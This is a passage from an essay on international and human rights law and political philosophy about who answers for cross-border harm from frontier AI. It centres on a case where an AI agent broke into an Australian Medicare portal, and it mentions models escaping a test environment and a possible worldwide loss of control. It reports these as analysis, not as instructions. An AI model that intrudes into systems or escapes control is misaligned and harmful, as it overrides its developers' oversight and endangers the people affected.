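The law on cyber operations comes closest to the facts of the Medicare case, but it is no more settled. In 2015 a UN group of government experts agreed on a voluntary norm that states should not knowingly allow their territory to be used to commit internationally wrongful acts by digital means. The group explained in 2021 that the norm applies once a state is aware of such an act or another state has notified it in good faith. The state then has to take reasonable steps, but it need not monitor all digital activity on its territory. UNIDIR reports that some governments consider the norm binding and that states still disagree about how much a state must know and how serious the harm must be. It is also unclear whether a private company's agent commits an internationally wrongful act when it breaks into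 a server by mistake. Under this norm, Australia would have a stronger claim over a second intrusion if it had notified Washington of the first.

Private ownership of the laboratories is a smaller obstacle. A state is responsible for its own failure to regulate, so nobody has to show that the company acted on the state's behalf. In 1986, after a disaster at the Swiss chemical company Sandoz polluted the Rhine, the Swiss government acknowledged that it had failed to regulate the industry adequately. When the Commission was drafting its articles, developing countries resisted a presumption that a state knows the risks of activities on its territory. Pemmaraju links their concern to the gas leak at Bhopal, in India, where an American company controlled the plant and the knowledge of its dangers. The United States and China would struggle to make the same objection, because their frontier developers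 are domestic companies and both governments have the expertise to examine them.

Foreseeability is a harder question. Under the 2001 articles, a state does not bear the risk of unforeseeable consequences, though it must keep looking for dangerous activities, and a court would ask what a properly informed observer should have known. Just Security's *Governing AI Agents Globally* expresses doubt that responsibility extends to actions of AI agents that nobody could predict. Much depends on how broadly the event is described. Nobody could have predicted that an agent researching medicines would enter one particular Australian portal. It was easier to foresee that an agent with tools and an internet connection might force its way past an obstacle, and OpenAI had seen its models escape a test environment in late May. The public evidence came in July, after the Medicare intrusion. The US government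 could therefore say that it had little warning in June 2026, but it could not say the same about a similar intrusion today.

Causation matters mainly for compensation. After the climate opinion, a state can demand that a breach stop without proving harm, but it must still show that the breach caused its losses to get compensation. In the Medicare case, the causal chain from agent to server is short and OpenAI has described it, but Australia would also have to show that a reasonable American rule would have prevented the intrusion. With an open-weight model, the chain also includes whoever downloaded and changed it. Several developers in both leading states might have contributed to a worldwide loss of control. The climate opinion helps here because the Court did not let a state excuse itself by pointing to other states' emissions. By the same reasoning, a leading state could not defend a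 reckless project by arguing that its rival would have built the same system.

Scholars are therefore cautious in applying the rule to AI. Just Security concludes that states "arguably" have a duty of care when they allow AI agents to be developed and used on their territory, and includes harm from malfunction as well as misuse. For hostile AI-enabled operations that fall short of force, Luo (2026) finds a legal basis for early risk management in due diligence, and practical tools in compute governance, meaning control over the computing power that AI requires. Neither establishes that a court would apply the duty to an accident at an AI company. Extending the duty to such accidents has good support in *Trail Smelter* and *Corfu Channel*, which protected people and property, and it is difficult to see why a law that protects a river from a foreign factory should not also protect a hospital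 from a foreign AI agent. But this is an argument about what the existing rule implies, and a leading state could dispute it in good faith.

### Who pays after an accident

Even if the rule applies, a state that took proper care owes nothing under it when harm happens anyway. The International Law Commission separated compensation from prevention in 1992 and completed principles on allocating losses in 2006. According to the Commission, those principles leave intact any claim against a state that failed to prevent harm. But the Commission intended them to have the same scope as the 2001 articles, so the limit to physical consequences raises the same doubt about whether they cover harm from AI.

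A victim would more often have to sue the company. Tran (2026), in *Unbounded Harms, Bounded Law*, describes how hard this is across borders. The parties may dispute which country's courts should hear the case and which law applies, and the victim has to prove fault in an opaque system with parts from several companies. In one example, a business in South-East Asia builds a medical chatbot on an American open-source model, and the chatbot gives false health information. The business's liability is fairly clear, but the American developer's is not. In a real case, an Australian mayor considered suing OpenAI after ChatGPT falsely implicated him in a foreign bribery scandal, but the claim did not go ahead.

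Tran looks to strict liability, under which victims need not prove fault, and to shared compensation funds like those for vaccine injuries. States have accepted strict liability for themselves in at least one field. Under the 1972 Space Liability Convention, a state that launches an object into space must pay for the damage it does on the ground, however careful the state was. In 1981 the Soviet Union agreed to pay Canada three million Canadian dollars after a nuclear-powered satellite scattered debris across the Canadian north. Tran does not propose a comparable institution for AI because the states that would have to create it are rivals. Strict liability could give developers a reason to avoid moderate accidents, but no company or fund could pay for a global catastrophe, and many victims might not survive to receive compensation.

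### Who could bring a claim, and where

An injured state may demand that a wrongdoer end the breach, refrain from repeating it, and repair the damage. Australia would be the natural claimant over the Medicare portal. Before a worldwide loss of control, however, no state has suffered an injury of its own. The climate opinion offers a basis for claims without such an injury. The Court held that states owe their duties to protect the climate, and to prevent significant environmental harm across borders, to all other states. Any state, injured or not, may invoke a breach of these duties, which lawyers call *erga omnes*. A post on Völkerrechtsblog argues that they include procedural duties such as assessing risks. If the same reasoning applied to AI, Kenya or Vanuatu could call on the United States to assess the risk of losing control of a new model. Either state could demand compliance, but not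 compensation for itself, because it would not have suffered a loss.

A state with the right to complain may still have no court that can hear its case. The ICJ can decide a dispute only if both states consent. Some states accept its compulsory jurisdiction in advance, but the United States withdrew its acceptance in the mid-1980s, after the Court agreed to hear Nicaragua's case about American support for armed rebels, and the People's Republic of China has never accepted. States can also consent by treaty or for a single case, and *Trail Smelter* reached its tribunal only because Canada agreed. But neither the United States nor China has joined a treaty that would send a dispute about AI safety to the Court.

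In 2014 the Marshall Islands, a small Pacific state where the United States had tested nuclear weapons, brought claims at the International Court of Justice against all nine nuclear-armed states, accusing them of failing to negotiate disarmament in good faith. It argued that they owed this duty to every state. Only Britain, India and Pakistan had accepted the Court's compulsory jurisdiction. The other six, including the United States and China, did not consent, so the cases against them never began. In October 2016 the Court dismissed the remaining three cases without deciding whether the duty had been broken. It held that no legal dispute had existed when the Marshall Islands applied, because the three states could not have been aware that the Marshall Islands opposed their conduct. In the British case the judges split eight to eight, and the president's casting vote decided it.

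An exposed state can avoid the second problem by putting its legal claim to the other government in writing before it goes to court. The complaint that Albanese made public went to the head of OpenAI, so it did not establish a dispute with the United States. A documented request under article 11 would work better, but the court would still lack the other government's consent to hear the case. An injured state could instead use countermeasures, which are proportionate steps that would normally be unlawful, such as suspending a treaty obligation. Few exposed states could safely do this to the United States or China. The UN Security Council is no more promising, since both leading states have a veto there.

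An advisory opinion does not require states' consent. The General Assembly can put a legal question to the ICJ by a vote in which no state has a veto, as it did over nuclear weapons and climate change. It could ask whether the duty to prevent harm extends beyond the environment, and what that duty requires of a state whose companies develop frontier AI. A finding that the duty does extend that far would not be binding, but would make it harder for a leading state to deny that any duty exists. The Court might also disappoint the states that sought the opinion. In 1996 it could not decide whether using nuclear weapons would be unlawful when a state's survival was at stake, and a similarly divided Court might confine the no-harm rule to the environment.

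No government appears to have proposed asking the International Court of Justice for an advisory opinion on AI. Just Security recommends that the UN appoint a special rapporteur on AI and human rights, but does not mention an advisory opinion. The Court's climate opinion came 28 months after the General Assembly requested it, long enough for several generations of frontier models to appear. The International Law Commission could address the same question in its project on due diligence, without a request to the Court, but its earlier work on prevention lasted from 1978 to 2001.

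## The view that the right to life binds states beyond their borders

Governments owe the no-harm duty to each other, whereas human rights law gives individuals a right to life that they keep whether or not their government complains on their behalf. The main treaty is the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights of 1966, which has 174 parties. Article 6 gives every human being a right to life and requires the law to protect it from threats of any kind, so a claimant would not have to show that AI damages the environment or acts through "physical consequences". But the covenant helps exposed states only if a government owes this duty to people in other countries.

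### From the right to life to a duty to regulate AI

In *Confronting Catastrophic Risk* (2025), the Hong Kong law professors Druzin, Boute and Ramsden argue that the right to life already obliges states to regulate AI because it might cause human extinction. Human rights treaties do not bind private companies directly, so a rule against killing by the state would miss most frontier developers, but states must also protect people from private parties. The UN Human Rights Committee, the expert body that monitors the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights, set out this duty in its *General comment No. 36* (2018). States must take reasonable measures against "reasonably foreseeable threats" to life, including threats from companies, as long as the burden is not disproportionate, and a state may break this duty even if nobody dies.

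The European Court of Human Rights has applied the duty to protect life to a natural disaster, so the threat need not come from a human being. Druzin and colleagues infer that the duty also covers an AI system that nobody controls any longer.

Uncertainty about the risk is a greater difficulty. When someone accuses the police of failing to prevent a killing, the European Court asks whether the authorities knew or should have known of a "real and immediate risk" to that person. An AI catastrophe without an agreed probability or date would fail this test. Druzin and colleagues therefore rely on the precautionary principle, under which a lack of scientific certainty is no reason to postpone action against serious or irreversible damage. They argue that the principle has become a general principle of international law and human rights bodies already use it to protect life. The European Court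 has required governments to regulate dangerous activities, such as running a waste tip or a reservoir near people's homes, before disaster happens. In a complaint by Torres Strait Islanders against Australia, the Human Rights Committee considered the effects of sea-level rise 10 to 15 years ahead.

On this argument, a government with frontier developers would have to assess the risk, license and supervise the work, investigate deaths and compensate for them. Druzin and colleagues would also require developers to show that a product is safe before selling it, though they concede that this reversal of the burden of proof lacks enough international support. This requirement would not have stopped the Medicare intrusion, because OpenAI never put that model on the market.

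The precedents do not fully support the argument. People knew that waste tips and reservoirs could kill, even if they didn't know when. The Human Rights Committee endorsed precaution in a passage on the environment, and it found no breach of the right to life in the Torres Strait case, partly because Australia still had time to protect the islands. A government could likewise reply that it has time to act before AI becomes uncontrollable. That reply is less convincing for AI than for rising seas, because nobody can measure how close a loss of control is in the way scientists measure sea levels.

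Critics also object that precaution gives up sure benefits to avoid a speculative danger. They cite the legal scholar Cass Sunstein's criticism of the precautionary principle, but Druzin and colleagues reply that Sunstein accepts a version of it for catastrophes to which nobody can assign a probability. This answers the claim that precaution has no place here, though it does not settle how much precaution is enough. The Rio Declaration of 1992, the best-known statement of the principle, calls for "cost-effective measures". That wording supports extra safety tests much better than it supports a ban on new models.

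### What brings a person abroad under a treaty

Druzin and colleagues devote one short paragraph to people in other countries. They conclude that a state is responsible for threats to life that leave its territory and that this "clearly" includes threats from AI. The law is much less clear than they suggest. They rely mainly on an opinion of the Inter-American Court of Human Rights and do not discuss a contrary European decision in that paragraph.

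Most human rights treaties protect people within a state's "jurisdiction", which here means a relationship between the state and a person that makes the treaty apply, not a court's power to hear a case. Courts and committees have used four tests to decide when that relationship exists across a border. Suppose an American company's AI agent disables the ventilators in a Kenyan hospital and patients die.

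| Test | When a treaty protects someone abroad | Typical case | The Kenyan patients |
|---|---|---|---|
| Control of territory | The state effectively controls the place where the person is | Turkey's occupation of northern Cyprus | Not protected |
| Control of persons | The state has physical power over the person | Uruguayan agents seizing an exile in Argentina | Not protected |
| Control of the source | The state controls the activity that causes the harm | Pollution from a factory across the border | Protected if the harm was foreseeable and the causal link holds |
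| Impact on the right | The state's activities affect the person's life directly and foreseeably | An air strike on a foreign town | Protected if the effect was direct and foreseeable enough |

The US government's control over American developers is hard to deny after its order to Anthropic in June 2026. If an AI escapes human control, however, a government could argue that it cannot control a source that nobody controls. The best answer is that the test applies to the period before the escape, when the government could still have regulated the developer. By the same reasoning, the relevant period for an open-weight model is before its release.

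Foreseeability is harder to prove. Under the precautionary principle, a claimant may not have to prove that a catastrophe is likely, but the two wider tests still require a foreseeable effect on people abroad. So a government might have a duty to protect its own residents from an uncertain danger but no such duty to people abroad. A claimant abroad would have to persuade a court to apply the principle when deciding whom the treaty protects, as well as what the state must do.

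### How courts and committees have ruled

The UN Human Rights Committee defines the duty most broadly. Its general comment extends a state's duty to everyone over whose enjoyment of the right to life the state has power or effective control, including people abroad whom its activities affect "in a direct and reasonably foreseeable manner". The comment also requires states to make sure that companies based on their territory respect the right to life of people elsewhere. Northeastern University School of Law's *UN Human Rights Committee Clarifies, Expands Guidance on Right to Life* (2018) notes that the older test required control over the person, while this one requires control only over the person's enjoyment of the right. An African human rights ruling in the online collection of IHRDA, a legal institute in the Gambia, uses nearly the same wording and also covers companies.

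The Committee has been more careful in actual cases. It applied the formula against Italy after a migrant boat sank in the Mediterranean in 2013, outside Italian waters. But the passengers had telephoned the Italian authorities for help and an Italian navy ship was nearby, so the Committee could identify a particular relationship between Italy and the people on board. A government that licenses an AI laboratory has no such relationship with a patient in Kenya. The Committee supports its rule on companies by citing a complaint against Canada about Canadian firms' building work in a West Bank settlement. In that case, it accepted that a state may have to control its companies' activities abroad, but dismissed the complaint because the claimants had not shown a sufficient connection between Canada's conduct and their injury.

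The Inter-American Court of Human Rights based jurisdiction on control of the source of harm in Advisory Opinion 23/17 (November 2017). Colombia had asked about large building projects in the Caribbean that could damage the sea and the lives of people in neighbouring countries. The Court reasoned that the state where an activity takes place is the one able to prevent the damage, so people abroad come under that state's jurisdiction if there is a causal link between what happens on its territory and the violation of their rights. *A New Extraterritorial Jurisdictional Link Recognised by the IACtHR* (Berkes, 2018) describes this as a third basis for jurisdiction, alongside control of territory and control of persons.

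Druzin and colleagues rely mainly on this opinion, and its reasoning applies to a laboratory as well as a building site. But the Court was answering a question about environmental damage, and it stresses in its summary that jurisdiction outside a state's territory is exceptional and that judges should interpret it restrictively. The opinion was also advisory, so the Court did not have to decide whether any state was responsible.

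The UN Committee on the Rights of the Child applied the Inter-American test in 2021. In *Sacchi*, sixteen children from several countries complained that Argentina, Brazil, France, Germany and Turkey were doing too little about climate change. The Committee held that Argentina controlled emissions from its territory because it could regulate the sources and enforce its rules. It also found the harm foreseeable, since Argentina had known about climate change for decades and had signed treaties on it. The Committee did not accept other countries' emissions as an excuse. The complaint still failed because the children had not first tried the Argentine courts. ASIL's *The CRC Decision in Sacchi v. Argentina* records nearly identical decisions for the other four states.

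*Sacchi* is the most useful ruling for an exposed population, but two parts of its reasoning would be hard to apply to AI. Nobody contested Argentina's knowledge of climate change, whereas the UN's scientific panel on AI gives no probability for a severe loss of control. The Committee on the Rights of the Child also accepted the children as victims because they had already suffered real harm, such as asthma made worse by wildfire smoke. Before an AI catastrophe, no one could show such harm, so a claimant would have to rely on the Human Rights Committee's view that a threat to life can violate the right to life even if nobody dies.

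The other main line of authority is stated most clearly in the European Court of Human Rights' *Duarte Agostinho and Others v. Portugal and 32 Others* (2024). Six young people in Portugal brought the case against 33 states, whose emissions they blamed for heatwaves and wildfires. They asked for a special test of jurisdiction suited to climate change, as Columbia Law School's *On the Duarte Agostinho Decision* (2024) explains. The judges accepted that states have ultimate control over emission-producing activities on their territory and that those emissions affect people elsewhere. But they refused to base jurisdiction on this, because each state would then owe duties to people almost anywhere and could not foresee how far those duties went. In their view, such a test would turn the European Convention on Human Rights into a global climate treaty. They treated *Sacchi* and the Inter-American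 opinion as resting on a different idea of jurisdiction, which their own case law did not recognise.

The European Court of Human Rights therefore rejected the claims against the 32 other states for lack of jurisdiction. It also rejected the claim against Portugal, because the applicants had not gone to the Portuguese courts. Verfassungsblog's *States' Extraterritorial Jurisdiction for Climate-Related Impacts* (2024) finds the outcome consistent with the Court's earlier cases but sees a gap in human rights protection.

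The European objection is serious for AI, because a worldwide loss of control could affect everybody and a duty to prevent it would be owed to about eight billion people. But very few countries have frontier developers, whereas almost all emit greenhouse gases. An intrusion by one company's agent is also easier to trace than the effect of one country's emissions on one person's asthma. In such a case, control of the source is the better reasoned test. The American government can inspect a laboratory in California and the Kenyan government cannot, so a test based only on control of the hospital places no duty on the one government able to prevent the deaths.

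A later European case may offer a compromise. According to Jamali's *Caution and Silence*, the Court accepted in *Greenpeace Nordic* (2025) that a state must assess the climate effects of the fossil fuels it exports, even though other countries burn them. The duty was procedural, and the applicants were in Norway, the state they were suing. By analogy, a resident of Britain might demand that the British government assess, before release, the worldwide danger of a model built in London. Someone in Kenya could not bring that case but would benefit from the assessment.

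The International Court of Justice had the chance to settle the disagreement in its climate opinion of July 2025 but did not. It found that climate change may impair the right to life and that states must protect human rights from its effects. It repeated that a human rights treaty can apply outside a state's territory where the state exercises jurisdiction, and added that this depends on each treaty's wording. As Jamali points out, the Court did not apply this to climate harm or discuss *Duarte Agostinho*. It also observed that human rights treaties and customary law differ in scope, which Jamali reads as leaving room for duties across borders to develop in customary law. But he acknowledges that these customary duties come from environmental and general international law, not from human rights. If so, a claimant who cannot use a treaty must rely on the no-harm rule and needs a government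 to bring the claim.

### What binds the United States and China

The United States ratified the covenant in 1992 but denies that it protects people abroad. The dispute is largely about the word "and" in the phrase "within its territory and subject to its jurisdiction", which article 2 uses to define whose rights a state must respect and ensure. The American government reads "and" literally, so a person must meet both conditions, while the UN Human Rights Committee says the covenant protects anyone who meets either. The US State Department's *Memorandum Opinion on the Geographic Scope of the International Covenant* (2010) traces the American position to a brief oral answer that the department's legal adviser gave the Committee in 1995. The Committee has repeatedly urged the United States to change its position, most recently in its 2023 review.

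Harold Koh, the legal adviser who wrote the 2010 memorandum, thought the strict position was wrong. He argued that the United States must respect the rights of people under its control anywhere in the world, but he limited the duty to protect people from third parties to those on American territory. The government did not adopt even this view. A claim about a private company's AI concerns protection from a third party, so it would also fail on Koh's reading. The usual reason for the limit, that a state should not police another state's territory, has little force here because the United States would be regulating a company at home.

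China signed the covenant in 1998 but has not ratified it. A signatory must not defeat a treaty's object and purpose, but does not have to carry out its detailed duties. The positions are reversed for the Convention on the Rights of the Child, which also protects the right to life. China ratified it in 1992, while the United States has only signed it. *Sacchi* therefore interprets a treaty that binds China, although China has not agreed to let the Committee hear complaints against it. Druzin and colleagues add that the right to life is customary law and so binds states that have joined no treaty. That would give China a duty to its own population, but would not establish that the customary right protects foreigners.

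The duty to foreigners might hardly matter for a catastrophe that threatened everyone. Americans are within the United States' jurisdiction on any test. If the right to life obliges the United States to protect them from human extinction, the necessary precautions would also protect Kenyans and Australians. The dispute over jurisdiction matters most for harm that falls mainly abroad, such as an AI agent's attack on poorly defended hospitals in other countries. The right-to-life argument does not cover the Medicare intrusion, because it endangered nobody's life.

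### Who could complain, and what they could win

An individual can complain to the Human Rights Committee only about a state that has accepted its complaints procedure. Neither leading state has done so, and neither belongs to the European human rights system. The children in *Sacchi* similarly left the United States and China, the two largest emitters, out of their complaint because the Committee on the Rights of the Child could not hear a complaint against them.

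A foreigner harmed by an American AI system could still petition the Inter-American Commission on Human Rights in Washington. The United States has not ratified the American Convention, but the Commission reviews its conduct under a 1948 declaration of rights. In 2005 Inuit from Canada and Alaska petitioned the Commission about American greenhouse gas emissions. The Commission declined to process the petition because it did not contain enough information to establish a possible violation. A successful petition leads only to recommendations, which the United States does not regard as binding.

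The petitioner would normally have to go to the American courts first. When the Senate approved the covenant, it declared that the main articles were not self-executing, so nobody can rely on them directly in an American court. A victim could sue the company for negligence instead and might win damages, but that claim would not depend on the right to life. In *Sacchi*, the Committee on the Rights of the Child said that claimants need not bring hopeless cases at home, but that merely doubting their chances does not excuse them. No comparable international petition is available against China.

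A government could also complain about the United States under article 41 of the covenant, which lets the Human Rights Committee consider complaints between states that have agreed to the procedure. The United States, Australia, Canada and Britain have all agreed, but no state used the procedure in its first forty years. Australia, for example, could write that inadequate regulation of AI endangered Australian lives to the US government, which would have three months to reply with a written explanation. If the two had not settled the matter within six months, either could refer it to the Committee, which would offer to mediate. If mediation failed, the Committee could do little more than report the facts and attach both sides' arguments.

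Even so, a complaint under article 41 would oblige the American government to give a formal answer. The government would probably first object that the covenant does not protect Australians in Australia. The Committee could not order it to test a model or let foreign inspectors into a laboratory. The covenant's periodic reviews are an easier way to raise the same question, because campaigners and researchers from any country can send evidence to the Committee before it examines the United States. Those reviews also end in recommendations.

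People in exposed states have their clearest claim against their own governments. Under the general comment, a state must protect people on its territory from foreign companies operating there. Australia allows individuals to complain to the Committee, so an Australian whose life was at risk from a foreign AI system could, after trying the Australian courts, ask the Committee to find that the Australian government had done too little. The government's duty might include securing hospital computers and pressing the US government for information about the risks.

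## The view that people put at risk are owed a say

Exposed states could not readily enforce a claim against the United States or China under the no-harm rule or the right to life, but people can have a justified complaint even when no court will hear it. Some philosophers argue that anyone who puts others at risk owes them something, whatever the law requires. Others appeal to the democratic principle that people should have a say in decisions that affect them, or argue that nobody is free while living at someone else's mercy. Any of these arguments could give an exposed state moral standing, but they lead to different demands.

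### Imposing risk without consent

The American philosopher Robert Nozick (1974), in *Anarchy, State, and Utopia*, treats each person's rights as a boundary that others need consent to cross. He considers a system that would let anyone cross it if they paid full compensation, enough to leave the victim no worse off by the victim's own judgment. He rejects the system partly because of the fear it would cause. A person who broke an arm in a fall and won $2,000 in damages might feel lucky. But if a stranger announced that he might break your arm next month, and would pay you $2,000 if he did, you would spend the month dreading it. Paying the victims would not compensate the others who had been afraid. The system would also let the person crossing the boundary keep the whole profit, when he would usually have had to pay more to get consent first. Some injuries may also be impossible to compensate.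 An AI company that promised to pay for any damage would therefore answer only part of the complaint against it.

Banning every risk that people have not agreed to would let any one person block ordinary activities such as driving. Anyone who drives through a town slightly raises its residents' chance of dying, so every resident would have to consent. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Risk* (2007) calls the result "a society of stalemates". Philosophers know this as the paralysis problem. Holm (2016), in *A Right against Risk-Imposition and the Problem of Paralysis*, examines two solutions: counting only risks above some threshold as violations, or allowing people to infringe the right if they pay compensation. Holm finds serious practical problems with both and concludes that the paralysis problem seems fatal to a right against risk.

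Nozick saw why it is hard to set a threshold for the probability of a harm multiplied by its size, above which a risk would violate someone's rights. In the natural-rights tradition, stealing even a penny violates someone's rights. Since the tradition sets no minimum for harms that are certain, it has no principled way to set one for harms that are only possible. With loss of control of AI, nobody could calculate the figure anyway, because nobody knows the probability.

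Comparing total benefits with total expected harm avoids paralysis but can be very unfair. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of choosing between exposing one person to a 90% chance of death and exposing a hundred people to a 1% chance each. The first option would be chosen because it has fewer expected deaths (0.9 rather than 1), even though it puts one person in far greater danger. An AI project that benefited the world on balance could be judged acceptable in the same way, even if its risks fell mainly on poorly defended hospitals in a few countries.

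Nozick considers three possible rules for a risky act. Applied to AI, they would work roughly like this:

| Rule | Medicare intrusion | Worldwide loss of control |
|---|---|---|
| Ban the act, even if it turns out to harm nobody | OpenAI may not send agents onto the open internet without consent abroad | No company may build a model that might escape control |
| Allow it if the actor pays those actually harmed | OpenAI pays for Australia's investigation and repairs | Probably nobody could pay, and many victims would be dead |
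| Allow it if the actor pays everyone exposed | OpenAI pays a small sum to every country whose sites its agents might enter | The developer pays some eight billion people in advance |

Nozick thinks paying everyone exposed to a risk is fairer than the alternatives but would be enormously cumbersome. He also points out that someone has to decide which risky activities are valuable enough to allow. People accept trains and mines but would forbid a compulsory game of Russian roulette, even if the gun had enough empty chambers to make the game no more dangerous. Without a government, people have no common body entitled to make such decisions, and states have no such body for frontier AI.

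Most philosophers who reject a total ban look for conditions that make a risk acceptable, such as reciprocity. The legal philosopher Charles Fried, whose proposal Nozick discusses, suggested that people would agree to let each other impose ordinary risks of death because each gains the same freedom. A driver, for example, endangers other people and accepts the danger from their driving. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy extends the idea to exchanges of different risks and benefits, provided the whole system is equitable and benefits the person exposed. Kenya has no frontier developers, so it cannot impose a similar risk in return, but Kenyans might gain enough from American models in medicine or education to make the exchange fair. The US export order of June 2026 weakened that defence because it withheld the benefits of two models from foreigners but left them exposed to the risks.

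Other conditions concern how the developer behaves. Someone who drops a brick from a high building without checking the street below has done wrong even if it hits nobody, because checking would have taken almost no effort. By the same reasoning, a developer must take precautions that impose little burden compared with the danger. The developer should also be able to justify the remaining risk to the people who bear it. Steigleder (2012) argues in *Risk and Rights* that an acceptable risk has to respect the rights of those who impose it as well as those exposed to it. A justification would therefore have to include what the developer and its customers would lose if the work stopped.

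A further condition is compensation, which Endörfer (2025) discusses in *Contractualism and Compensation for Risk Impositions*. Contractualism is the theory that an act is wrong if people could reasonably reject any principle that permitted it. Endörfer expects compensation for harm from highly beneficial but risky activities to play a very important part in a compromise, because prohibiting them would often be too burdensome. Compensation works for an intrusion that takes up some of a government's staff time, but not for a global catastrophe.

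These conditions would entitle an exposed state to reasons, cheap precautions and compensation for ordinary damage. It would also need enough information to judge whether the reasons were good. It would not normally have a veto, but Nozick allows for an exception. He argues that people living near a factory need not compensate the manufacturer for making it stop using a very risky process. Exposed states could cite this example to argue that they owe a reckless AI project nothing for halting it. Nozick suggests that people who forbid someone an important activity that almost everyone does, such as driving, owe compensation for the disadvantage, but people who forbid Russian roulette or an especially dangerous manufacturing process do not. Only a handful of companies build frontier AI, so it looks more like the factory than like driving. But this test determines only who pays for a ban, and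 exposed states would still have to show that the risk was great enough to justify one.

### A say for everyone affected

Even if unanimous consent is too much to ask, people at risk might still claim a part in the decision. Under the all-affected principle, everyone whose interests a decision affects should have a say in it. Warren (2017), in *The All Affected Interests Principle*, traces its appeal to a basic intuition about what democracy is good for, which is that people without a say are likely to be subject to forces they can hardly control. But most democracies give votes to citizens within a territory. Fung and Gray, introducing a collection of essays on the principle, describe people whose interests a democracy profoundly affects but who have no democratic way to influence it. A Kenyan patient is in this position with respect to American law on AI.

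Deciding who counts as affected is hard. The political philosopher Robert Goodin (2007), in *Enfranchising All Affected Interests, and Its Alternatives*, argues that the obvious answer, everyone whom the decision actually affects, is circular. Suppose that American law forbade companies to test agents on the open internet and Congress was voting on whether to allow it. Kenyans would be affected, and so entitled to a vote, only if Congress voted yes, because otherwise nothing would change for them. But the result may depend on who votes, so nobody could draw up the list of voters until the vote was over.

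Goodin therefore extends the principle to everyone a decision might affect, whatever options might come up. This includes nearly everyone on nearly every question. Kenyans would get a vote on American AI law, and Americans would get one on Kenya's hospital budget. Goodin accepts a worldwide electorate as the ideal and treats as second best more modest arrangements, such as limiting what a group may decide about outsiders or making it compensate them. Critics reply that philosophers wanted the principle to show where one electorate should end and another begin, and that Goodin's version cannot do this.

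A worldwide loss of control is a better case for the principle than most, because it could kill people everywhere. Tännsjö's *Future People, the All Affected Principle, and the Limits of the Aggregation Model of Democracy* (2007) distinguishes giving all affected people an equal chance to take part from giving them influence in proportion to their stakes. Under the proportional version, other countries would have little influence over minor intrusions and a great deal over a risk of extinction. If stakes were measured only in lives, Americans would have about 4% of the influence over that risk, though their share would rise if the larger benefits to the country building the AI also counted.

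The principle gives a say to people, and their governments may represent them poorly. If each state had one vote, Vanuatu's 300,000 or so people would have as much say as India's 1.4 billion. An authoritarian government might also claim a say on behalf of people it never consults.

Other philosophers would give a vote only to people over whom a law claims authority. Arash Abizadeh argues that a state must justify its laws democratically to everyone it coerces, including foreigners whom its border guards threaten with force. David Miller replies that a closed border does not coerce would-be migrants, because it blocks one option and leaves others open. He also thinks democracy needs a stable group of citizens who trust one another.

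Neither view would give Kenyans a vote on American safety tests, since a law requiring the tests would bind American companies, not Kenyans. Foreigners might even have a stronger claim to a vote on the export order of June 2026, which singled them out by nationality, than on decisions that could lead to a fatal loss of control. This may be acceptable as a rule about votes, but it is much less plausible as a rule about who deserves a hearing, because people can have an urgent reason to object to a decision even if whoever makes it has no authority over them.

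A say can be less than a vote. Exposed states could speak at hearings, comment on draft safety standards or hold seats on the body that writes them. The all-affected principle supports at least this much, and it also supports giving states the information they would need to contribute usefully. Even Goodin's version gives nobody a veto, because a voter in a worldwide electorate can be outvoted.

### Living at another's mercy

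Republicans in political philosophy think that freedom requires more than being left alone. Philip Pettit, the best-known modern republican, uses the old example of a slave with a kind master. The master never interferes, but the slave is still unfree because the master could do so at any time and nobody would stop him. Republicans say that one party dominates another if it can interfere in the other's life without having to consider the other's interests. They think this unchecked power is wrong even if it is never used.

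This argument suits the Medicare intrusion better than one about damage, because the agent did little harm but Australia depended on OpenAI to find and report the intrusion. However cooperative OpenAI has been since, a republican would say that Australia should not have to rely on the good will of a foreign company or of a government that Australians cannot vote out.

Accidents are harder to describe as domination. A storm can kill people without dominating them, and an agent that escapes its developer is not carrying out the developer's wishes. Republicans can answer that people decided to run the agent, knew that others would bear some of the risk and could have chosen differently. *Dominating Risk Impositions* (Maheshwari and Nyholm, 2022) likewise links domination to imposed risk. On this account, the developer has power over outsiders even before an agent escapes, because it can decide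 how much danger they live with.

Another objection is that the argument covers too much. Any driver could run down a pedestrian, but nobody thinks that drivers dominate pedestrians. A republican can reply that police and courts keep drivers in check. Governments have far fewer checks on one another, which strengthens the complaint about AI but also means that it applies to more than AI. By the same reasoning, states with nuclear weapons dominate most of the world. Some republicans would accept this conclusion, while a critic could argue that it makes domination between states too common to justify any particular demand about AI.

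If the wrong is unchecked power, compensation cannot fix it. Voluntary disclosure helps only a little, because the company can stop disclosing whenever it likes. An exposed state would need a secure right to information and some way to challenge decisions before a body independent of the company. Giving each state a veto would go too far even on republican grounds, because Vanuatu could then halt an American project for any reason, which would also be unchecked power. A shared body could avoid this if rules limited its powers and its members could hold it to account.

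### The arguments in public debate

Disputes over who should write the rules for AI include arguments about who is owed a say. In June 2026 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, proposed compulsory independent tests for models above a threshold of computing power, with governments able to block or reverse the deployment of a model that failed. Amodei also wanted a coalition of democracies to coordinate regulation, share advanced chips with trusted partners and restrict adversaries' access. In *The Limits of a Coalition of Democracies*, an article for the Toda Peace Institute in Tokyo, Ryan (2026) welcomes the tests but objects to the closed coalition.

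Ryan argues that such a coalition would lack verification and legitimacy. Inspectors need to see the places where the risks arise, including those outside the coalition, and people are unlikely to cooperate with rules they had no part in making. Amodei mentions developing countries only once in his essay, as recipients of benefits, although weak cyber defences and overstretched health systems make many of them especially vulnerable. Ryan adds that a coalition undermines any claim to democratic authority by shutting others out.

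Verification and legitimacy are reasons to include different countries. Verification requires China's participation because China has the other frontier developers, and including Kenya would not give anyone access to Chinese laboratories. Legitimacy is the better argument for including Kenya, but Ryan gives two versions of it. The first, that those who must comply with rules should help shape them, does little for a country with no frontier developers to regulate. The second, that those exposed to the danger should help write the rules, is close to the all-affected principle and would give Kenya a claim.

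Ryan would give the states most exposed to biological and cyber risks a central role in setting standards for testing and reporting. The article also proposes a UN General Assembly process on verification and a new body, with broader legitimacy than any one coalition, that could certify the most dangerous systems and restrict them where necessary. Exposed states would then have a voice and a share in a collective power to block, but no individual veto. Ryan acknowledges that verification is difficult and concludes that governments should start early. The article cites the negotiations on biological weapons inspections, which collapsed in 2001 after the United States rejected the draft.

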